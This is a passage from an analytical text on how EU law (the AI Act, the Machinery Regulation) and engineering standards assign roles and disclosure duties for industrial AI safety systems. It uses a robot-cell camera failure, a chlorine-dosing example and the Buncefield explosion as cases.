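The provider knew the weak point of its model, the plant knew the weak point of its cell, and each knew enough to ask the other a question. Nobody could have predicted that the system would miss this worker on this night, but that does not create a responsibility gap, because responsibility does not require a prediction that specific.

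The cloud company and the maker of the edge computer only contributed and were paid, and they had no reason to know what the system was for. The base-model supplier was in nearly the same position, and it had disclosed that its model did worse on dark images.

The integrator is the hardest to judge. It noticed the corner and recommended a camera, which is more than anyone else did, and by November it had no control over the cell. But it tested the system only during the day and handed over an installation it knew was incomplete. It might say that it had no choice once the customer had refused to pay. When officials make this defense, Thompson asks which alternatives they realistically had. The integrator could have left the fence standing on that side of the cell, which would have cost the plant very little.

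## Who counts as provider or user, and how a company changes role

The law assigns the jobs of testing an AI system, writing its manual and monitoring it by role, because they must be done before anyone gets hurt. This works well while each company stays in its role, but companies in industrial AI often step outside their roles. Plants adapt the systems they buy, integrators combine products from several makers, and providers keep changing a product long after the sale.

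### The AI Act's definitions

The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change the definitions of provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and uses its own name or trademark when it places the system on the market or puts it into service, whether or not anyone pays for it. "Placing on the market" means being the first to supply it in the EU. "Putting into service" means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes.

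Whether a company is the provider depends on whose name the system is first supplied under, not on who wrote the code. A company that orders a system from a software house and sells it under its own brand is the provider. The deployer is whoever uses the system "under its authority", which is the plant, since the employee at the panel works under the plant's authority. The Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers and distributors, so the employee who operates the robot cell is not an operator in the Act's sense.

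The Act does not define "integrator". An integrator that resells the camera system is a distributor, a company in the supply chain that makes a system available without being its provider or importer. If the plant bought the system itself and the integrator only installs it, the integrator is a third party unless it does something that makes it a provider.

The roles matter most for high-risk AI systems. The provider of such a system has to manage its risks, document it and put it through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. A deployer mainly has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs. The provider has many more duties, and they cost more to meet. None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they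 start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's direct regime, so these rules will not govern the cameras in the robot cell. Suppose instead that a waterworks buys an AI system that analyses sensor readings and closes a chlorine valve when the dose looks dangerous. Annex III lists safety components in the water supply, so the system is high-risk and the Act applies in full.

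### Three ways to become a provider

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* lists three events that turn a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party into the provider of a high-risk system.

The simplest way for a company to become a provider is to put its name on the system. An integrator that builds the chlorine system into its own control cabinet and sells the cabinet under its own logo becomes the provider, even if it hasn't changed the code. The companies can agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.

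A company can also become a provider by substantially modifying a system. A modification is substantial if it is made after the system has gone on the market or into service and the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Whether a plant becomes a provider therefore depends partly on which changes the original provider covered in its assessment before the sale. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that this gives providers a strategic choice. If they assess a wide range of future changes at the start, their customers can make those changes freely. If they assess only the system as sold, whoever changes it has to reassess it.

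The last way a company becomes a provider is by changing an ordinary system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The intended purpose is whatever the provider specified in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A general-purpose language model has no assessed purpose in this field, so a waterworks that connects one to the chlorine valve becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the model stays the same.

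The outcome is less clear when nobody makes such a decision. The waterworks might give all staff a general AI assistant for writing reports. Someone might then paste in alarm logs to get a summary, and within a few months the night shift could be asking it which valve to close. Schnurr describes similar cases in recruitment and universities, where it is unclear when everyday use amounts to a new purpose. A low threshold would turn many organisations that have only bought an office tool into providers. The rule fits AI agents even less well, because they may take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned, as a step towards another goal.

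A separate rule covers products that remain under the Act's direct regime, such as lifts. A lift manufacturer is the provider of an AI safety component if it sells the component as part of its lift and under its own name, regardless of who developed the software.

### What the first provider still owes

Once another company becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system", but it remains the provider of every other copy it has sold. It must also cooperate with the new provider. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. These duties are all subject to the protection of trade secrets.

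The failure modes are the valuable part for the biscuit plant, because its manual left them vague. It is a little strange that a company may have to change a system to gain this particular right to ask.

A provider can also opt out of the duty to cooperate with the new provider by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that sold an office assistant and never intended it to control a chlorine valve. But a waterworks that ignores the restriction takes on a provider's duties without the information needed to meet them, while its customers still depend on the water being safe. Schnurr notes that it is unclear what form the restriction must take and whether the provider has to back it up with technical barriers. The Act also requires suppliers of parts for a high-risk system to agree in writing on what help they will give, with no matching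 opt-out.

Schnurr finds no rule that directly requires a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A plant could therefore retrain its model and become the provider without telling the original one, whose next automatic update could overwrite the retrained model.

### The Machinery Regulation

The relevant law for the robot cell is the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027 and has its own definition of substantial modification. A physical or digital change to a machine already in use is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The hazard or risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable and strong. A company that makes such a change becomes the manufacturer of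 whatever the change affects.

Schnurr traces the definitions of substantial modification in the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act to the same tradition in EU product law, which the Commission summarised in its non-binding *Blue Guide* of 2022. Under the Guide, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment and alters the hazard or raises the risk. The AI Act's test is whether compliance "is affected", without specifying for better or worse, whereas the Machinery Regulation's test is whether the danger has grown.

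If the biscuit plant's project had taken place under the new Regulation, taking down the fence and connecting cameras to the robot's controller would almost certainly have been a substantial modification, because people could then walk up to a moving arm and only a new protective device kept them safe. The integrator carried out the work, so it would have been the manufacturer of the modified cell and would have had to declare, on its sole responsibility, that the cell met the safety requirements. It could hardly have done that while recommending a third camera for a corner the other two could not see, and the plant's refusal to pay for the camera would not have excused it. The plant might have been the manufacturer instead if it had designed the new layout and hired the integrator only to carry it out.

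### How engineers divide the roles

Engineers divided up this work long before the AI Act. The robot safety standard ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part for manufacturers, covering the robot as a product, and another for integrators, covering complete applications and cells. The user runs the cell and is responsible for the people who work with it. IEC 62443, a standard for protecting industrial control systems against attack, distinguishes the product supplier, which makes the hardware or software; the service provider, which installs or maintains it; and the asset owner, which is responsible for the system in its plant.

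| Company | AI Act, where it applies | Machinery Regulation | ISO 10218 | IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-system provider | Provider | Manufacturer of a safety component | No role of its own | Product supplier; also service provider if it maintains the system |
| Robot maker | None, unless it supplies the AI | Manufacturer of the robot | Manufacturer | Product supplier |
| Integrator | None of its own; often distributor, sometimes provider | Manufacturer of the cell | Integrator | Service provider |
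| Plant that buys the system | Deployer | None as maker | User | Asset owner |
| Plant that builds its own | Provider and deployer | Manufacturer | Integrator and user | All three |

The schemes are consistent on the company that makes a product and the company that runs it, but they differ on the integrator. ISO 10218 gives the integrator a large share of the safety work, while the AI Act gives it duties only if it resells, rebrands or changes something. The ISO 10218 division is better for a robot cell, because many of the dangers arise only when the integrator puts the parts together.

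The standards also define roles by activity, so a company takes on a role by doing the work and can hold several at once. Under the AI Act, a company can acquire a role through a single event, perhaps without noticing. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so an integrator that ignores ISO 10218 may not have breached any obligation, though it is still an integrator.

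### A plant that builds its own AI

If the waterworks develops the chlorine system itself, it is only a developer until it first uses the system for its intended purpose. It then becomes the provider, because "putting into service" includes a company's own use, and it is also the deployer. The same applies if it pays a contractor to write custom software and runs it under the waterworks' name. If the contractor supplies a product under its own brand, the contractor is the provider.

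It is hard to say when development ends. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions, for which high-risk systems have a separate procedure with a written plan and official oversight. A waterworks that runs its model alongside the old controller, with no connection to the valve, is probably still testing. Once the model can close the valve, even on a trial basis, it is hard to argue that the exemption covers it. It is also unclear what "under its own name" means for an unnamed program used only in-house, but the sensible reading is that a company can't escape the duties by leaving its software unlabelled.

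### A plant that retrains a bought model

The vendor is the provider before the retraining. Whether it remains the provider afterwards depends on its initial assessment. If the vendor planned for customers to retrain the model each year on new readings, and set limits and tests for the result, it remains the provider as long as the plant keeps to them. If the vendor made no such plan, the plant becomes the provider as soon as the retraining affects compliance.

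What counts as affecting compliance is still disputed. Suppose the waterworks tests the old and new versions on records of 200 past dosing faults, 180 from ordinary weather and 20 from the days after storms. The old version detects 160 of the ordinary faults and 17 of the storm faults, or 177 in all. The new one detects 174 and 11, or 185 in all. A plant that checked only the total would think the new version was an improvement, although it is considerably worse after storms, when the water is hardest to treat. Schnurr suggests asking whether a change significantly affects performance, or qualities such as robustness and bias. By that test this retraining looks substantial, but the Act contains no threshold.

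Changing a setting raises the same problem in a milder form. The provider supplied the sensitivity dial in the earlier example, so it foresaw a change such as turning the dial to 3, and the plant would normally remain a user. Schnurr still considers adjustments through a vendor's own interface unclear cases, because they can change the risk without changing any code or training data. If the provider never assessed settings below 5, its argument that it planned for a setting of 3 is weak.

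### An integrator that raises the robot's speed

An integrator that chooses the speed while building the cell is doing its normal job and is the cell's manufacturer anyway. It is harder to determine the role of a second integrator that speeds up the line a year later.

The faster the arm moves, the farther away the system must detect people. Suppose the cameras and controller take 0.3 seconds to react, and the arm, moving at 1 metre per second, then takes 0.4 seconds to stop. Engineers commonly assume a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. In those 0.7 seconds the person covers 1.12 metres and the arm another 0.5, so the system must detect people at least 1.62 metres away. At 1.5 metres per second, with the same braking force, the arm takes 0.6 seconds to stop and the required distance grows to 2.34 metres.

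If the first integrator's documentation allows the higher speed and gives the right distance for it, the change was foreseen and the first integrator remains the manufacturer. If the documentation does not allow it and the cameras' range is too short, the cell needs another sensor connected to its safety controls, and the second integrator becomes the manufacturer. The answer is less clear if the documentation does not allow the higher speed but the cameras have enough range and somebody only has to enter a new distance, because the risk has increased but arguably no new protective device is necessary.

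If the second integrator raises the speed but installs no new device, it should not be able to claim on that basis that it made no substantial modification. The definition depends on what the extra risk requires, even if nobody has installed it.

### A provider that updates the system remotely

A provider that modifies its own system remains the provider, but the modified system may count as a new product. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, even by its own provider. Under the Blue Guide, software updates count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, and the company does not have to repeat tests on aspects that have not changed.

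If the update at the biscuit plant reduced needless slowdowns by requiring stronger evidence before the output became "person near", it changed a safety threshold. Schnurr includes this among the changes that can alter a system's risk, so the provider would find it hard to call the update maintenance. Under the Machinery Regulation, the integrator is the manufacturer of the cell, even though the provider made the cameras' software. But if the update made the cell dangerous enough to need a fence again, the provider may have substantially modified the whole cell by digital means, and could then count as its manufacturer.

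An update to one AI system can also degrade another that nobody has changed. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses AI systems from several vendors. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and its provider recalibrates it on newer data. The original assessment planned for this, so the recalibration is not a substantial modification. But an alarm system on the ward sets its thresholds by those scores and now works less well. The same could happen in any plant where one model's output sets another's limits. No provider has made a substantial modification, and the Act does not make clear who has to assess the combination.

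### A system that goes on learning

Under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after delivery are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. The original provider therefore remains the provider as long as the system stays within those limits. Matthias's self-adapting lift would be a fairly easy case under this rule. The manufacturer would have had to decide beforehand how far the program could change.

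The rule is less clear about learning that goes beyond the limits. Article 25 transfers the provider's role to a party that *makes* a substantial modification, but nobody planned this change and it is unclear who made it. The plant supplied the data by running its process, and the provider wrote the learning procedure and failed to keep it within bounds. Unless the plant switched off a safeguard or deliberately fed the system unsuitable data, the provider is the more reasonable choice, because only the provider could have built in a way to stop the learning at the limits.

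### The missing guidelines

The European Commission must issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification, though the text in its *Article 96* sets no deadline for either. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised to publish both during 2026, but neither appears to have come out by early December. The Portuguese government's list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, mentions a consultation on guidelines covering Article 25 that closed on 23 June 2026, but gives no date for those on substantial modification. The Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), which summarises a meeting of national representatives on 18 November, mentions neither document.

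For now, the nearest official guidance comes under another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products and defines substantial modification in a very similar way. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced guidance that explains substantial modification, among other subjects, and contains 67 practical examples. According to Schnurr, the test in the draft was whether a software update brings new or greater risks than the original assessment anticipated, for instance by opening a new way to attack the product. This method is useful for remote updates to industrial AI, but the examples are less useful because a secure update can still make a camera system miss people.

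### When a safety improvement brings new duties

The rules on modification can discourage the people best placed to make a system safer from doing so. Suppose that retraining the chlorine system on local data would cost the waterworks €5,000 and prevent €15,000 of expected harm a year. If retraining also made the waterworks a provider, and the assessment and documentation cost €60,000, it would take more than four years for the benefits to exceed the costs. The waterworks would pay the full cost, while most of the benefit would go to people who drink the water, so it might well leave the old model running. The law would have made a precaution more expensive for the party Calabresi would call the cheapest cost avoider.

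Schnurr warns against reading "substantial modification" so broadly that providers and deployers stop improving their systems for fear of new obligations, and recommends that routine changes not count as one. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include companies and regulators, in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Companies that update software constantly would benefit from his recommendation, though CERRE says its members bear no responsibility for the content. The argument is plausible, but Schnurr offers no data on how often this fear stops anyone from improving a system.

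Companies have another reason to leave old systems alone. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Act will cover high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if somebody significantly modifies them (systems used by public authorities are treated separately). A private plant can therefore keep an old, mediocre system outside the high-risk rules for years by not improving it.

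Still, some of the deterrence is justified. The retrained model that did better overall but worse after storms shows why a plant shouldn't change a safety system without testing it properly. But it is wasteful to make a plant take on all of a maker's duties when a good test of one change would be enough. The Machinery Regulation is better here than the AI Act, because it doesn't count a change that only reduces danger as a substantial modification, so the biscuit plant could have added the third camera without becoming a manufacturer. A plant that relies on this rule still has to know that its change made nothing worse, which for a trained model again requires testing.

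Exempting every small change from the rule is also risky, because small losses can add up. If a model detects 97% of people and each of ten updates lowers that by half a percentage point, it ends at 92%. No single update looks serious, but the system now misses eight people in a hundred instead of three. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but concedes that this would create more work. The extra work seems justified for a system that protects people.

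The rules also miss some dangerous changes. When the biscuit plant turned off half the lights and handed out dark jackets, it remained a user because it had changed neither the software nor the machine. If it had carefully retrained the model to recognise those jackets in the dark, it might have become a maker. The plant could have avoided this by leaving the retraining to the provider. It could have sent the provider the complaint from the shift log and a few hundred night-shift images, and the provider could have tested a new version and released it under its own name.

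## Transparency: what each company must tell the others

A company that knows of a danger has a duty to tell those who can act on it. People usually call this transparency, but they also use the word for several other kinds of openness, and a company can practise some without the others. The provider of the camera system could publish its source code and let every customer tour its test hall without telling the biscuit plant how often the system misses a crouching worker.

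### Four things called transparency

The provider must first tell the user what the system is for, where it works and how often it fails, because only the provider has the test results. The user needs this information before the system is installed.

An explanation of a single output is for the operator, who may want to know, for example, which readings led an AI system to recommend closing the chlorine valve at the waterworks. The provider has to build this feature, and the user has to train people to read the explanations. The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret their output correctly, and to describe any explanatory features "where applicable". It does not require providers to explain every output.

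Records are for investigators. Under the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, a high-risk system must log events automatically, and whichever company controls the logs must keep them for at least six months. Providers must also give authorities access to the logs they control if they receive a reasoned request. The Act lists what a log must contain for remote biometric identification but has no such list for industrial systems, so a log could consist only of times and outputs. Such a log would show that the output was "no person" when the arm hit the worker, but running the earlier version of the model again would require the stored images. Six months can also be too short, because the waterworks needs readings from the previous autumn to find out whether its system has become worse at handling autumn storms.

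Finally, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. This gives them a chance to object, and Tan and Hoffmann write that workers and works councils fear surveillance and replacement by machines. But the employer only has to say that workers will be subject to the system, not how well it works. The injured worker could see the cameras, but she also needed to know that they might miss her behind a pallet. EU workplace safety law does require employers to inform workers about risks, but an employer can't warn workers about a limitation it doesn't know about.

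### From the provider to the user

Article 13 of the AI Act specifies what the provider of a high-risk system must put in the instructions for use. Article 13 will cover the chlorine system but not the robot cell, though its list is a good one for any industrial AI.

| Information | What Article 13 requires | What the biscuit plant needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The use the provider had in mind | Whether the cameras may replace a fence or only supplement one |
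| Tested conditions and error rates | The accuracy found in tests and expected in use, and circumstances that may affect it | Misses per thousand entries, in full view and partly hidden, at a stated light level |
| Known failures | Foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may endanger people | Crouching behind a pallet, or wearing dark clothes in dim light |
| Planned changes | Changes to the system and its performance that the provider settled in its initial assessment | What an automatic update may alter |
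| Upkeep | Maintenance, expected lifetime and software updates | How often to clean the lenses and repeat the walking test |
| Logs | How to collect, store and interpret them | Where the images are and how long they stay there |

The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". If a provider lists forty hazards at equal length, the list may be complete, but few people will read as far as the most important one. Instructions are also harder to keep correct for software than for a pump, because an update can make the printed figures wrong. Even if the provider of the camera system had published its error rates, it would have had to publish new ones for the new version.

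A more serious weakness is that Article 13 was drafted on the assumption that the instructions go to the deployer. At the biscuit plant, the integrator placed the cameras without seeing the provider's test figures.

### A useless warning and a useful one

The manual warned that poor light and partly hidden people "may reduce performance". This is true of every camera ever made. A reader cannot tell whether the system misses one more person in ten thousand or one in three, or what to do about it. The provider could have written something like this instead (the figures are invented):

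> **Limits of person detection, model version 2.1.** We tested this version with one person at a time entering the cell, in light of 300 lux or more. It missed 2 of 4,000 people in full view and 4 of 1,000 people who were at least half hidden. We have not tested it below 300 lux, or with dark clothing against a dark floor. In those conditions, lock the arm at its slow speed or keep people out with a fence. Every place within the arm's reach where a person could stand, kneel or crouch must be in clear view of at least one camera. Fence off any place the cameras cannot see. If the system misses someone, the panel shows no warning and the arm may hit that person at full speed. Repeat the walking test, including crouching, after every software update and every change to the lighting, work clothes or layout. If the arm ever fails to slow down for someone, stop using the system, save the images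 and call us.

With these figures, the plant can estimate its own risk. If workers enter the cell 20 times a day and are partly hidden on 5 of those occasions, the expected number of misses in good light is 15 × 0.0005 + 5 × 0.004 = 0.0275 a day, or about one every 36 days. Most would be harmless because the arm would be somewhere else. Still, a manager who had seen this number would probably have kept the fence. Giving counts instead of percentages also shows how thin the evidence is, since another 1,000 partly hidden people might easily produce two misses or seven.

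Some customers would still buy a system with such a notice and keep their fence, although the provider may object that nobody would buy it. Others would decide against it, and a plant that was about to remove its fence should hesitate.

### From the user to the provider

The provider knows little about conditions inside the factory. Before installation, it needs to know how bright the hall is, what people wear and where they walk. Afterwards, it needs to know about changes to any of these and about near misses, such as the one recorded in the log, when the arm "didn't slow down for me".

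The AI Act covers only part of this. If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. But the Act defines a serious incident largely by the harm that follows, such as death, serious injury or serious damage to property. A near miss doesn't qualify, so the plant would have to report one only if it recognised it as a sign of danger under the first, vaguer rule.

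No article specifically requires a user to report that it has switched off half the lights. But if the instructions set a minimum of 300 lux, a plant that goes below it breaches its own duty to follow them. A more exact notice from the provider therefore makes the user's obligations more exact, which may be one reason customers do not always press for better notices.

It is more practical for the user to report only when it wants to go outside the limits the provider has stated, or when something goes wrong inside them, than to report every change. A provider with 500 customers cannot assess each new lamp. Even then, a plant has a motive to keep quiet, because an email about a near miss proves that it knew of the danger, and a court may later see that email.

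### Component suppliers and machine data

A provider can only pass on what its suppliers have told it. Article 25(4) of the AI Act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools, services or components to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The European Commission's AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms.

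If the rule applied to the robot cell, the base-model supplier's remark about dark images would belong in such an agreement, along with a commitment to specify how dark is meant. The plant would not be a party to the agreement, so it would still depend on the provider's manual to learn what the supplier had disclosed.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives a company that owns or rents a connected machine the right to obtain the data generated by its use of the machine and to have them sent to a third party, such as an independent maintenance firm. If the camera system stored its images on the provider's servers, the plant could demand them and hire somebody else to look for people the system missed. The right does not cover the provider's test results. The Act's preamble also excludes information that a company derives from the data with complex proprietary algorithms.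 A provider might argue that this excludes the system's "no person" outputs, and hand over only the images.

### The Buncefield explosion

Withheld or misunderstood information can destroy a plant even when no AI is involved. Early on 11 December 2005, a fuel depot exploded at Buncefield, near Hemel Hempstead in England. The fullest account of the causes is *Buncefield*, published in 2011 by the COMAH Competent Authority. This was the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulated major accident hazards in England and Wales.

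Tank 912 held up to 6 million litres of petrol. A gauge displayed the level in the control room, with three alarms set at increasing heights. The final safeguard, above them, was an independent switch that would sound another alarm and close the pipeline valves. The tank's floating lid was supposed to trigger the switch by lifting a weight.

TAV Engineering designed and made this switch. Motherwell Control Systems 2003, a contractor, ordered it from TAV, installed it in July 2004 and maintained the gauge. The site belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture of Total and Chevron that had a board but no employees. Total UK ran the site from day to day.

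A lever on the switch allowed staff to test it without filling the tank. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, the horizontal position was for normal use, and lowering it disabled the switch. The lowered position was only for customers who bought the switch to detect a tank running low, so it had no purpose on Tank 912. A padlock kept the lever horizontal. Without one, someone could leave the lever down, or it could drop by itself. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), a reissue of a 2006 warning, pointed out that such a switch could be disabled in normal operation and still seem to work when tested.

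Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and left it off. TAV knew that its switches went to hazardous sites, but did not make clear how critical the padlock was or ask what this switch was for. Motherwell did not obtain the necessary data from TAV, so it had none to give its customer. Nobody working at the site knew that the lever needed securing.

Supervisors also did not reliably report faults to Motherwell. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called Motherwell. They recorded only some of these faults. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck, and Motherwell never examined why its staff had to keep coming back.

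On the Saturday evening, petrol began flowing into the tank. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck again, so none of its three alarms could sound, and the supervisors, who relied on them, had no warning. The switch did nothing either, and by 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. Staff elsewhere controlled the pipeline, and the supervisors did not know that its flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. The vapour formed a cloud about 360 metres across. At 6:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was nearly empty at that hour. Process Engineering's *Buncefield trial ends with modest fines for safety and pollution offences*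 (2010) gives an estimated cost of more than £1 billion.

### The convictions

Criminal proceedings against five companies ended in July 2010.

| Company | Part in the events | Outcome | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the site | Pleaded guilty to two safety offences and water pollution | £3.6 million |
| HOSL | Was legally in charge of the site | Found guilty of failing to take measures against major accidents; pleaded guilty to pollution | £1.45 million |
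| British Pipeline Agency | Ran the neighbouring site, which also leaked | Pleaded guilty to failing to take measures against major accidents, and to pollution | £300,000 |
| Motherwell | Installed the switch and maintained the gauge | Found guilty of failing to protect people other than its employees | £1,000 |
| TAV | Designed and made the switch | Found guilty of the same offence | £1,000 |

The sources give different fines for Total. The Competent Authority lists two safety fines of £1 million each, whereas SHP Online's *£5.3m fine for Buncefield devastation*, written on the day of the sentence, gives £3 million for safety and £600,000 for pollution. The £3 million figure is more likely to be correct because it fits the total of almost £10 million in fines and costs in HSE's *Buncefield response*.

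A court convicted a manufacturer and an installer of failing to protect people at a depot that neither of them ran. These convictions are a better guide to the companies' blame than the £1,000 fines. According to SHP Online, TAV was dormant and Motherwell was in liquidation, so there was probably little money to take.

The investigators also did not excuse one company because another had failed to inform it. They wrote that Motherwell should have been able to rely on TAV, but that Motherwell's staff should still have known better. HOSL had not acted as an "intelligent customer". The duties to tell and to ask overlapped on purpose, so that one company's lapse need not lead to disaster, but at Buncefield all three companies lapsed.

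HSE's later checklist, *TAV 'Checkable' Level Switches*, is close to what TAV should have supplied from the start. It identifies the affected models by the numbers on their labels, describes the levers for anyone who can't find the label, explains how to test and lock them, and states that an unsecured switch may not work. TAV also added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal, which is better than any notice because it doesn't depend on people reading instructions.

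The robot cell also had a misleading test. The integrator's daytime walking test showed nothing about a person crouching in the dark. AI makes the problem harder in other ways. One sentence would have explained the padlock, and an inspector could see that it was missing. A trained model may have many weak spots that are invisible from outside, some of them unknown even to its provider, so the provider has to search for them before it can disclose them.

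### Trade secrets and plant data

Providers often reply that detailed disclosure would expose trade secrets. In EU law, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Test results might qualify, but knowing that a system has a miss rate of 4 in 1,000 does not help a competitor build a better model, and a competitor could buy the system and measure the rate itself. Most of the remaining value of keeping the rate secret comes from customers not knowing about a danger, which is a poor reason for secrecy.

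The objection is much stronger for the model's internal workings and for its training images, some of which came from three earlier customers' plants. The biscuit plant needs to know which light levels, clothing and postures the images covered, but it doesn't need the images themselves or the internal workings. The provider can describe what the images covered without showing them.

The AI Act broadly follows this distinction. Article 13 makes no exception for trade secrets, so a provider cannot use them to justify leaving error rates out of the instructions. The Act does expressly protect trade secrets when an original provider hands over documents to a company that has taken over its role. Authorities can demand full technical documentation but must treat it as confidential.

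Users also have secrets to protect. Tan and Hoffmann note that industrial data can reveal production know-how, supplier relationships, finances and personal details. Ideally, they would like companies to share data along the whole value chain, because larger datasets make AI more robust, particularly if they include rare events such as plant shutdowns. They concede that such sharing conflicts with the business interests of both vendors and customers. At present, companies share data mainly under two-party contracts or in consortia such as Catena-X in the car industry.

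A plant may reasonably worry that the provider will train on its data and sell the improved model to a rival. This can be serious for process data, since an oven's temperature curve is practically a recipe. Reporting a safety problem requires much less data. The plant can send a few images with the faces blurred, along with the time and light level. A picture of someone crouching behind a pallet doesn't reveal how the plant makes its biscuits. The contract can restrict the provider to using the images to correct the fault, provided it can still warn other customers without naming the plant.

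At Buncefield, TAV did not properly explain what the padlock was for, and Motherwell assumed it already understood. Investigators did not find secrecy among the causes, and nobody had a commercial reason to hide the padlock's purpose. A rule about trade secrets would not have changed either company's behaviour.

### Do explanations help operators?

Tan and Hoffmann observe that plant staff switch off a system after one false output they cannot explain, which gives providers a commercial reason to offer explanations. They argue that even engineers who built a machine need an opaque model of it, because a detailed physical simulation of every machine would cost too much, whole production systems are too complex to simulate in real time, and plants are overhauled every few years without anyone updating the engineering data. They recommend explainable AI, a group of methods that show what influenced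 an output.

The best evidence in its favour comes from a factory experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). The World Economic Forum (2023) identifies the company as Siemens. Workers inspected electronic products with help from an AI system. A randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps, which used colour to mark the part of the image that had led to the system's output.

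| Result | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The heatmaps made workers trust the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong. This matters for Tan and Hoffmann's point because a worker who can recognise individual errors has less reason to switch everything off. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which tests explanations written by language models, cites the same experiment and adds that the heatmaps did not slow inspection.

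But these workers had the product in front of them and could check a marked spot at a glance. Results from a simulated chocolate factory are more mixed. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2024) had people look for faulty bars with and without highlights. People were faster with highlights, but the effect on errors depended heavily on how accurate the AI and its highlights were. A highlight in the wrong place may draw the eye away from the real fault.

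A bad explanation is more dangerous when operators cannot check it themselves. In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) used a simulated electric arc furnace, so they knew how much each input affected the process. They found that explanations were more correct when the underlying model had captured the process accurately. A poor model therefore tends to come with a poor explanation, and an operator who adjusts the furnace accordingly may be misled by both.

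Research suggests that many explanations are also written for the wrong reader. According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of the field, the standard methods list the inputs that most influenced an AI system's output. Data scientists can interpret these lists, but factory operators can rarely act on them. For example, when a method was applied to a system that monitors workers' fatigue, it identified the motion of a chest sensor and the maximum heart rate as the main predictors, which does not tell a supervisor whether somebody needs a break. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026), a manufacturing study, developers rated written explanations fairly consistently, while workers' ratings varied more. Unexplained technical terms confused some workers, and participants wanted a short summary first. These findings reflect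 opinions about clarity, and people can like an explanation that misleads them.

In the robot cell, explaining individual outputs would have helped little. The arm moves too fast for anyone to study a heatmap, the operator was watching three cells, and he had no reason to question an output of "no person". A simple brightness check would have been more useful. If the provider had recorded the light levels in its tests, the edge computer could have compared each image's brightness with them. When an image was darker than any tested, it could have shown "too dark, not tested" on the panel and kept the arm at its slow speed.

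## Safety: the duties of the maker and of the plant

A robot arm that stays slow in untested light protects people even if nobody looks at the panel. EU machinery law ranks such built-in measures above instructions in the manual, which protect only people who read and remember them. This ranking largely determines what a machine's maker has to do itself and what it may leave to the plant.

### Design, guard, warn

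The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to deal with danger in three steps, applied "in the order given" (text reproduced by the technical publisher Certifico). cecheck's guide *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* summarises the steps as design, safeguarding and user information. A manufacturer must first design out whatever danger it can, then put guards or sensors between people and the danger that remains, and finally warn users about the rest.

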